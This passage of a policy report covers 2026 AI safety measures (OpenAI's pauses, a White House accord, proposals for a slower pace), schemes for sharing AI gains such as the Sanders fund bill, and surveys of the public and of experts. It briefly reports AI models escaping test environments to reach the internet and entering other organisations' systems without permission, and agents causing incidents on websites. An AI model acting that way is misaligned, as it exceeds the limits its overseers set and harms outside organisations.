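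These rules address what went wrong in September. Thirty-five seconds is long enough for an agent to send many requests, so the barriers matter more than the off switch. The rules apply only to OpenAI, which enforces them itself. The company told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

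- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the auditors.

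The accord also says that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the companies had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. It does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and Gan notes that it does not require them to publish audit results. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

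The audits could still make each system safer, for example by finding a gap like the one at OpenAI before an agent does. But Gan's model implies that the accord would not slow the race, and that labs would speed up if audits made safety research more productive. This speedup would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings may let the companies reach further agreements, though competition law could make them wary of discussing speed.

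The signatories and the White House disagreed about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Basu, Sacks treated the work as finished.

### The campaign for a slower pace

Some employees of AI companies had already asked for more than audits. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By late September, Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signers at more than 1,300. The signers asked for the means to slow down, such as ways to check what other developers are doing, but not for an immediate halt.

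Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In November, Amodei described possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies building the most advanced AI would have to assess its risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

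The 90-day wait would slow progress more as AI research speeds up. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months and stops all work on the next one during the wait. Each generation would then take nine months, slowing progress by a third. If AI help had already cut the time to two months, the same wait would stretch it to five, slowing progress by 60 percent. These are upper limits, because developers could keep working with people and older models during the wait.

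A required wait would solve part of the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its own commitment. If every American developer waits 90 days, none of them gains on the others, but foreign developers would gain on them all. A foreign rival that was six months behind and kept working at full speed would close almost the whole gap during two full stops of 90 days.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The charge is plausible for some of the proposals, which could protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales but 20 percent for one with $100 million.

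The charge applies less well to the required wait, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait. The rule would mostly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up, though its effect would depend heavily on what counts as "much stronger" and who decides. A government could also exempt small developers from the other rules until their models reach a dangerous level of ability. Amodei's company would benefit from some versions of the law, but that does not show whether the law would reduce risk.

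OpenAI has proposed a different kind of common rule, under which all labs would stop at agreed levels of ability until they could show that their safeguards were adequate (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*). The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

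OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity would be easy to compare across companies if they all used the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the abilities that led to OpenAI's pauses.

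### Who bore the cost and whether rivals waited

| Decision | Who bore most of the cost | Whether rivals waited |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | Researchers who wanted the full model | No, two graduates copied it after about six months |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic and the customers it turned away | Not publicly known |
| Withholding the cryptography methods | Organisations that must replace their encryption sooner | Yes, both companies kept their methods secret |
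| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | No rival is publicly known to have joined |
| White House accord | The signatories, which must pay for controls and audits | The accord required no delay |

In these cases, developers accepted delays that left most of their business running. OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it paused training, and Anthropic kept selling its other models while it restricted Mythos. No developer has yet accepted a delay like the one in Gan's learn-then-replay policy, under which it would serve no customers for two and a half years.

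Acting alike on cryptography was easier for Anthropic and OpenAI than pausing training together has been for companies. Neither had much to gain from publishing an attack, and each would have been blamed if criminals used it. With a pause, a company that continues training can gain an advantage over one that stops.

Outsiders also bore the consequences when developers did not wait. Hugging Face suffered the attack that led to OpenAI's first pause, and federal agencies had to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done on their websites.

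### Why well-known cases can mislead

None of these cases shows what would have happened if the company had decided differently. Famous cases are also a biased sample for judging how often caution is worthwhile, because people notice some outcomes much more than others.

Suppose developers rush 100 releases and 5 of them cause serious harm. If only those 5 make the news, anyone who relied on news coverage would conclude that rushing a release always causes serious harm, even though it did so in 5 percent of cases.

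Suppose developers delay another 100 releases, and the delay prevents harm in 5 cases. The harm never happens, so those 5 delays look the same as the 95 that achieved nothing. People who remember GPT-2 might then conclude that developers always exaggerate the danger.

Companies also choose what to reveal. They have reason to announce a pause if it makes them look responsible or if they could not hide it after an incident, but much less reason to announce that they skipped a test, ignored a warning or abandoned a model because it was too dangerous.

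A better record would cover every major release decision and include the company's estimates of the danger of release and the losses from waiting, written before anyone knew the outcome. Outside evaluators could then compare those estimates with what happened. Over several years, this might show how well developers predict common harms such as fraud or software attacks. The comparison would be much less useful for catastrophes, because even a developer that badly underestimated the risk would probably look accurate until the first one happened.

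## Schemes for sharing the gains, past and proposed

Governments were sharing windfalls with their citizens long before companies released powerful AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and Norway has saved its oil money since the 1990s. AI companies' promises to share gains are newer, and OpenAI replaced its most ambitious one after six years. The proposals of 2026 would go further than any of these, but none has led to any payments yet.

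### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. A state corporation invests the money, and the governor appoints its trustees. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion, or about $123,000 per resident.

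The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022, fell to $1,000 in 2025 and is $1,200 in 2026, although the fund grew over those years. Payments vary so much because legislators decide each year how to divide the money between dividends and the state budget. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto.

The state can now draw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. Paying $1,200 to roughly 600,000 people costs $720 million, about a sixth of that draw. The rest helps pay for public services in a state with no income tax.

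The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend's effect on work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had looked similar before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

They suggest that some people chose to work less, but that residents also spent their dividends locally, so businesses hired more. This could explain why people worked less in the American cash trial, where the recipients were too few to affect local demand. Alaska's result is still weak evidence about life after automation. Few people can stop working on $1,200 a year, and extra spending creates jobs only if businesses meet the demand by hiring people instead of buying machines.

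Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund. The central bank manages the fund under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament. The fund invests only abroad, so the country's savings don't depend on its own economy. The British magazine Prospect puts the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen.

Norway spends money from its fund through the ordinary government budget instead of paying citizens a dividend. Under a guideline, the government spends an average of about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly the fund's expected return after inflation. That comes to about $11,700 per citizen, almost ten times Alaska's dividend. A government can therefore share a windfall widely without sending anyone a cheque, though citizens may find it harder to see what they are getting.

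### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap turned out to be easy to change. Journalists reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise it by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would rise to about 620 times after ten years.

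In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

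To see what the change did, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at an average of 50 times their investment, or $500 billion in total. The table leaves out the warrant.

| Total OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
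| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The cap resembled a windfall clause, because it paid the nonprofit nothing in ordinary outcomes and most of the money in extreme ones. With these numbers, the nonprofit gets more from the shares than it would have from the cap if OpenAI pays out less than about $676 billion, and less if OpenAI pays out more. Replacing the cap with shares therefore gave up much of the protection against one company's investors owning a large part of the economy.

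At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, the foundation's 26 percent stake would be worth $364 billion. But that percentage falls whenever the company sells new shares to others, and the public has no direct claim on the money. The foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, decide how to spend it. They have promised a first $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks.

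### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trust does not, however, entitle the public to any of the profit.

The money would come from the seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Dario Amodei described the pledge in January 2026. If the founders together owned 10 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, they would give away $80 billion, or about $10 for each person in the world. The other owners would keep their 90 percent.

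A pledge like this gives no person or country a right to the money, and the founders choose the causes. Unlike corporate giving, though, it takes nothing from other investors, because the founders donate their own shares.

### OpenAI's fund and the President's interest

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, including those who own no shares today. The proposal was part of a wider set of policies that also included faster help for displaced workers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026).

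One possible source of money is shares in AI companies. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company and hoped other developers would do the same. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $206 per US resident. A fund paying out 4 percent of that a year would give each resident about $8 annually.

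In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draw up a plan for a national wealth fund within 90 days. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reports that officials abandoned the idea in 2025 because of concern about the national debt. In June 2026, Trump said he would ask AI executives about "giving back something to the public".

His advisers disagreed about how to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the government opens with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports a public stake and prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Morales, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). David Sacks opposed government stakes and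 warned of nationalisation.

The government has some experience as an investor. Schena counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. The best known is a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, although other chipmakers' shares also rose. The income from these stakes goes to the government but is not reserved for any purpose. Government ownership of AI shares would likewise not guarantee that displaced workers received anything.

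Mueller reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. A deal would also probably need an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have transferred shares.

In September, Trump separately offered every American adult a $5,000 "dividend" if Republicans kept both houses of Congress. ABC News' *Trump defends proposed $5,000 dividend as 'reward'* (2026) cites an estimated cost of $1.3 trillion. The offer did not involve AI shares, and its condition was not met because Democrats won the November elections.

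### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would take half the equity of every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. Companies that also run other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days, so that the public would own half of the AI business and none of the others.

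Companies would pay in new shares rather than cash. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving the fraction of the company that each existing shareholder owns.

Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the shares at $7 trillion and promises an initial payment of more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The fund would hold around $20,600 for each of about 340 million residents. The bill's 5 percent payout rate would give each person $1,030 a year. A 4 percent rate would give about $820, and Norway's 3 percent about $620. If share prices halved, the 5 percent rate would give $515.

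| Fund | Value per resident | Yearly draw | Draw per resident | Cash to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $123,000 | About 5% | About $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Norway | $390,000 | About 3% | $11,700 | None |
| Sanders bill | $20,600 | 5% | $1,030 | Up to $1,030, if Congress approves it |

The cash might be hard to find, because the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come mostly from company dividends. Since other shareholders would receive dividends too, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he does not expect normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. If the companies paid out 0.5 percent of their value a year, each resident would get about $100.

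Congress would also have to approve the spending, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. Alaska's experience suggests that legislators will be tempted to reduce the cheques when the budget is tight.

Sanders's office calls the transfer a one-time tax, but companies would owe the fund more shares whenever they issued new ones to investors or employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, so the fund and the private shareholders each own $50 billion of it. The company then raises $10 billion from new investors and builds a data centre worth the same amount.

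The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund must own half, or $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves $45 billion for the earlier private shareholders. They have lost $5 billion on a project that broke even, and would have avoided the loss only if the data centre had been worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

This could discourage a lot of investment, because AI developers raise much of their money by selling shares. They could avoid the problem by borrowing or by spending profits, though many have little profit to spend. Congress could fix it by having the fund pay the same price as other investors for its later shares. That would follow Korinek and Lockwood's principle of sharing costs as well as gains, but the fund would then need cash.

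The bill would also give the public a say in how companies develop AI. The president would choose a seven-member commission from lists supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. The representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. Because the commission would hold exactly half the votes, it could block a shareholder decision but could not pass one alone.

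Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But the bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. The commission might therefore be able to slow one developer but not arrange a joint slowdown, which lowers the risk much more in Gan's model. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting safety decisions from this ban.

Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors (Fortune, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in August. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

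### South Korea, Britain and individual accounts

In March 2025, before he became South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung imagined a future Korean company like Nvidia in which the public owned 30 percent. His government has since created a 150 trillion won fund for AI, chips and other advanced industries. The fund mainly finances companies and does not pay a dividend to every citizen.

In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Winston Ma (2026) uses the examples of South Korea and Singapore to argue that governments should reinvest some of the gains from AI instead of only paying them out. Reinvestment could help a country build an industry of its own, but it does little for people who need money now.

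The British member of parliament Liam Byrne wants to expand an existing government fund for AI. His *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when companies use public money, data, infrastructure or other scarce assets. For example, the government could ask for shares in return for an earlier connection to the grid. Byrne notes that Microsoft and others have been offered connections as late as 2033, so an earlier one could be worth a great deal.

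This is closer to selling a public asset than to taxing existing owners, so it should discourage investment less than the Sanders bill would. But it raises money only where the government has something that companies need. Byrne hopes that sharing the gains will make the public more willing to accept data centres and use AI, so the fund could speed up deployment. In August 2026 the fund was one politician's proposal, and the British government is not publicly known to have adopted it.

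Anthropic has suggested several schemes, including a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector and capital accounts that would prioritize people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts that would give each adult $1,000 in a fund that tracks technology shares, at a total cost of about $270 billion. Limiting the accounts to households with less than $500,000 of wealth would cut the cost to $190 billion. Cannon suggests that donors could start with a $5 billion trial of a million accounts holding $5,000 each.

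Over the past decade, $1,000 invested in the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, would have gained $5,727, a return of 21 percent a year. Cannon accepts that that rate may not continue. At 7 percent a year, the gain over a decade would be $967.

Cannon also suggests opening accounts for workers only after unemployment in their sector reaches one and a half times its ten-year average. This would direct money to the people who need it most, but an account opened after layoffs start has no time to grow before its owner needs the money. Opening accounts earlier would help more, though the government would have to guess which jobs were at risk or pay everyone.

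### Objections to public ownership

One common objection is that the government would profit from the companies it has to regulate. The Miami Herald quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who worries that a government with shares would focus on making its investment pay off. Prospect suggests that Altman may regard 5 percent as a low price for protection from strict rules. It notes that Norway still issues licences for Arctic oil and gas projects despite its environmental ambitions, although Norway might have done that without a fund.

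OpenAI's offer of 5 percent is below the stake of about 8.4 percent at which the government in the earlier example would start to favour release. With a 50 percent stake, the government's shares would gain $4.5 billion on average from release, so it would favour release unless its own citizens suffered more than about 24 percent of the harm that the company could not pay for. A large stake is therefore much more dangerous than a small one if the government thinks mainly about money.

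The usual reply is to put the fund under independent managers. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, cites Canada's public pension fund as the clearest example. The fund's board, not politicians, chooses the managers and investments for more than C$700 billion. Changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement among the national and provincial governments.

Sanders, by contrast, would use the fund's votes to pursue public goals. Canada's safeguards would prevent politicians from abusing the shares, but also prevent the public from using them to make companies safer. The government could still relax the safety rules to raise the fund's income.

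The American Action Forum warns that putting government representatives with the same goals on every company's board could reduce competition. Models of AI races give some reason to want less competition over speed, but the same representatives could also let companies raise prices.

The Hoover Institution is also concerned that AI researchers, unlike an oil field, can leave when the government raises taxes and start a company elsewhere. The Sanders bill has rules against companies moving abroad to avoid the tax, but these would not stop founders from building their next company in another country.

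A fund made up only of AI shares also carries far more risk than Norway's, which spreads its money over thousands of companies. Sanders's office replies that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses instead of the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and anyone who had come to rely on its payments would lose income.

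For workers, however, concentrating a public fund in AI companies would strengthen the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood think such a fund provides. Gradually exchanging its AI shares for shares in other industries would make the payments steadier, but it would weaken this insurance, and the public would lose its votes in AI companies.

Even then, the payments might be too small. Prospect puts American wages at almost $12 trillion in 2024. A 5 percent payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or about 3 percent of those wages. If AI made the shares ten times as valuable, the payment would rise to about $10,300 per person. That would help a family of four a great deal but not replace most full-time salaries.

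Another problem is that a fund can take years to pay out. Alaska's fund received its first oil money five years before it paid a dividend, and a new AI fund that bought shares slowly might take even longer. Transferring existing shares could be faster, but it would help in time only if the companies started paying dividends before large numbers of people lost their jobs.

### Flu vaccines and the seabed

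National schemes leave out most of the world. Countries have tried to share gains internationally, usually through agreements made before anyone knew how large the gains would be.

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia didn't expect to be able to afford. After several years of talks, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under it, countries share their samples, and vaccine makers that want them sign contracts to supply benefits in return. A large manufacturer might promise to donate 10 percent of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, or to reserve that much at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also contribute a total of about $28 million a year.

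The annual payments have helped countries to prepare, but no flu pandemic has tested the larger promises since 2011. Governments might interfere with those promises in a pandemic. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Australia had a local manufacturer meet domestic needs before exporting vaccine to the United States. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply during the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Countries adopted a broader pandemic agreement in 2025 but left its rules for sharing samples and benefits to a later annex.

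Indonesia had some bargaining power because companies needed its samples. Most countries have less to withhold from AI developers, though some control minerals, electricity, sites for data centres or large markets.

Seabed mining is a less encouraging case. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) made minerals under the open ocean the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The convention also required mining companies to share their technology with an international enterprise that would compete with them.

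The United States and other industrial countries objected. A 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology transfer and weakened other obligations. Most of the objectors then joined, but the United States never did. The Authority has licensed exploration but has had no royalties from commercial mining to distribute. Countries had readily promised to share wealth that did not yet exist, and those with the technology to extract it then demanded better terms.

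In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, bypassing the International Seabed Authority. Within a week, a company had applied for a permit. A worldwide AI fund would be similarly weak if the countries with the leading developers stayed out.

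## Surveys of the public and of experts

A public fund or a limit on the pace of AI would have to survive elections, so it matters what voters want. Governments would also have to write many of the rules before AI's effects arrive, so they would rely on what experts expect. Recent surveys of both groups are mostly American.

### Half the stock of AI companies

In July 2026, news outlets reported that nearly seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. In *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, Diamant (2026) traces the figure to a June survey by the polling firm Verasight.

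For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight questioned 1,690 adults from its own panel on 18 and 19 June. Senator Sanders introduced his bill on the first of those days, so few of them can have followed any debate about it. Half read that an unnamed senator had proposed making AI companies hand over half of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Of these, 69 percent supported the idea, but only 21 percent supported it strongly. Among the other half, who saw Sanders's name, 64 percent supported it.

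Chance alone could explain a five-point gap, because each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59 percent without the name and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

Respondents could not answer "not sure". On three other questions in the survey that allowed it, between 33 and 56 percent said they were unsure or did not know enough. If a third of supporters and a third of opponents had done so here, 46 percent would have been in favour and 21 percent against. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents, but would not have been a majority.

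The question also left out the arguments against the transfer. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists some of them, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment.

A few weeks later, Verasight let 1,000 adults tick any of seven ideas for AI policy. According to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular idea, ticked by 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. Most people therefore want some action, but far fewer choose sharing the money when it is one option on a list.

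Support falls further when pollsters ask about government ownership in general. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that 23 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the government to own a significant part of a private company. The same month, The Washington Times (2025) covered an online poll of 600 people by PUP Research, which found "clear and bipartisan" support for the government's stake in Intel and linked that deal to competition with China. Some people who like a fund "owned by the American public" would probably reject "government ownership", even if both phrases described the same shares.

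### Policies with a price attached

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a more careful test of opinion, because its researchers told people how the government would pay for each policy and let them answer "unsure". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026:

- 69 economists
- 52 AI experts, about half of them from AI companies and half from policy organisations
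- 38 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments
- 401 members of the public, recruited online

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the work. The table shows the share of each group that would adopt a policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy and funding | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, from a small payroll tax | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
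| Longer and higher unemployment benefits, from payroll taxes on employers | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% tax on goods and services | 37% | 35% | 40% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI, paid out to consumers | 31% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more, from a 0.5% tax on goods and services | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

The basic income would leave most people better off. If shops passed the whole tax on to customers, an adult would receive $12,000 a year and lose money overall only if they spent more than $80,000 a year before tax. Even so, less than half of the public group supported it and 30 percent opposed it.

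Economists expected the basic income to lower the share of adults working or looking for work by 2 percentage points by 2030, about half the fall in the American cash trial, whose recipients were young and poor. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise the same share by 1 percentage point, more than any other policy on the list, but still rejected it by a wide margin. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that broader economic and social considerations matter more to economists than headline effects.

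All four groups liked retraining best. But the researchers asked about each policy without specifying how fast AI would improve, and several economists wrote that rapid automation could overwhelm retraining programmes. Support for retraining may therefore reflect a belief that AI will leave jobs that people can retrain for. The researchers did not ask about public ownership of AI companies, so the survey doesn't show whether economists share the public's apparent liking for it.

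### Testing and pace

In Verasight's June survey of Americans, 89 percent supported requiring independent evaluators to review companies' most powerful systems before deployment, including 91 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of Republicans. Also, 89 percent wanted companies to publish their safety results, and 81 percent would let the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk".

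Taken literally, that last condition would cover almost any AI system. A government would have to decide how much risk is too much without guidance from the survey answers.

Distrust of the companies may explain part of the support. Only 9 percent of Verasight's respondents thought companies propose AI regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they do so mainly to help themselves, much as David Sacks charged. Forty-nine percent said the government should have the final say in a safety dispute, and 15 percent said the companies should.

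Opinion Today (2026), a digest of polls, lists another survey from July 2026, in which the University of Maryland found that large majorities in both parties supported proposals to regulate AI. The survey covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. The university's programme usually shows people arguments for and against a proposal before asking their opinion, so its results are less likely to reflect first impressions.

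The evidence that the public wants AI to slow down is less direct. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 percent of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, but that covers much more than AI. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* is more direct, since fewer data centres would mean less computing for AI. But people may oppose data centres because of electricity prices or noise and have no view on how fast AI should advance.

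Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers also favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A survey can reach people who would never sign something like the AI employees' open letter. But "slowing or stopping" includes both people who would accept a 90-day wait and people who want a permanent ban.

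None of these answers shows what people would give up. Someone who supports testing might accept a delay of two months but not two years, or might change their mind if the delayed system could treat a relative's cancer. To use public opinion in a model like Bostrom's, a government would need to know how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk. Pollsters could ask, for example, whether people would accept a new medicine arriving a year later if the delay cut the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent.

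In Verasight's survey, 46 percent of respondents were very concerned about AI that people can no longer control, and 25 percent were very concerned about the United States falling behind China. The difference suggests, but does not show, that more people would choose caution, because respondents again rated each worry separately and did not have to choose between them.

People's behaviour is no better a guide. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that a majority of voters oppose data centres even though more people now use AI regularly. A person could reasonably keep using a chatbot and vote for a law that slows everyone down, because one person who stops using it loses its benefits and has almost no effect on the pace of AI.

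Public opinion can also change quickly. Napolitan News Service (2025) found in December that 40 percent of voters thought AI was bad for America, up 12 points since July. A government that justified a ten-year rule with one survey could soon find that the public's views had changed.

### What experts expect for growth and jobs

Karger and colleagues asked each group for forecasts, first without any assumption about AI progress and then assuming that progress is "rapid". In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2050 in that scenario.

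| Group | Yearly economic growth | Adults working or seeking work | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 4.5% | 58% | 80% |
| Level when the survey began or latest before it | 2.4% | 63% | 71% |

These are large changes but much smaller than those assumed in many models. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, a planner who expects 10 percent growth starts using AI if the annual risk is below about 1.7 percent. With the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. A government that believed these forecasts should therefore be more careful than one that expected explosive growth.

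The economists expected workers' share of income to fall from 55 percent to 45 percent in the rapid scenario, and the AI experts expected it to fall to 40 percent. Workers as a group could still earn more, because the economy would be larger. Karger and colleagues project that it would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in the economists' general forecast, in which workers receive half. With the economists' 45 percent share, total pay in the rapid scenario would be about $24.6 trillion instead of $21.9 trillion, though it would be divided among fewer workers.

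A wage tax could also still raise enough revenue. If workers received 45 percent of output, Korinek and Lockwood's formula gives a maximum revenue of about 37 percent of output, well above the 25 percent that all American taxes now raise. If the economists are right, the collapse of the tax base that Korinek and Lockwood worry about would not happen by 2050.

But the median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. The researchers pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that less than 45 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. A government planning for that possibility would need to do far more than retrain workers.

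The sample is also small and unusual. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey, even with pay of $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for differences in opinion between economists who like forecasting AI and those who ignored the invitation.

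Voters seem gloomier. A Fox News poll in April 2026 found that 56 percent think AI hurts job creation and 21 percent think it helps, while 42 percent think it hurts the national economy and 27 percent think it helps. However, in the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey, the public group expected a larger increase in growth from AI than the economists did. People can expect the economy to grow and still think they will be worse off, so a poll about whether AI "hurts the economy" may not measure the same thing as a growth forecast.

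### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not settle their argument, at least until its effects showed up in data on growth and jobs.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. This suggests that the staff and the public disagree mostly about AI's abilities.

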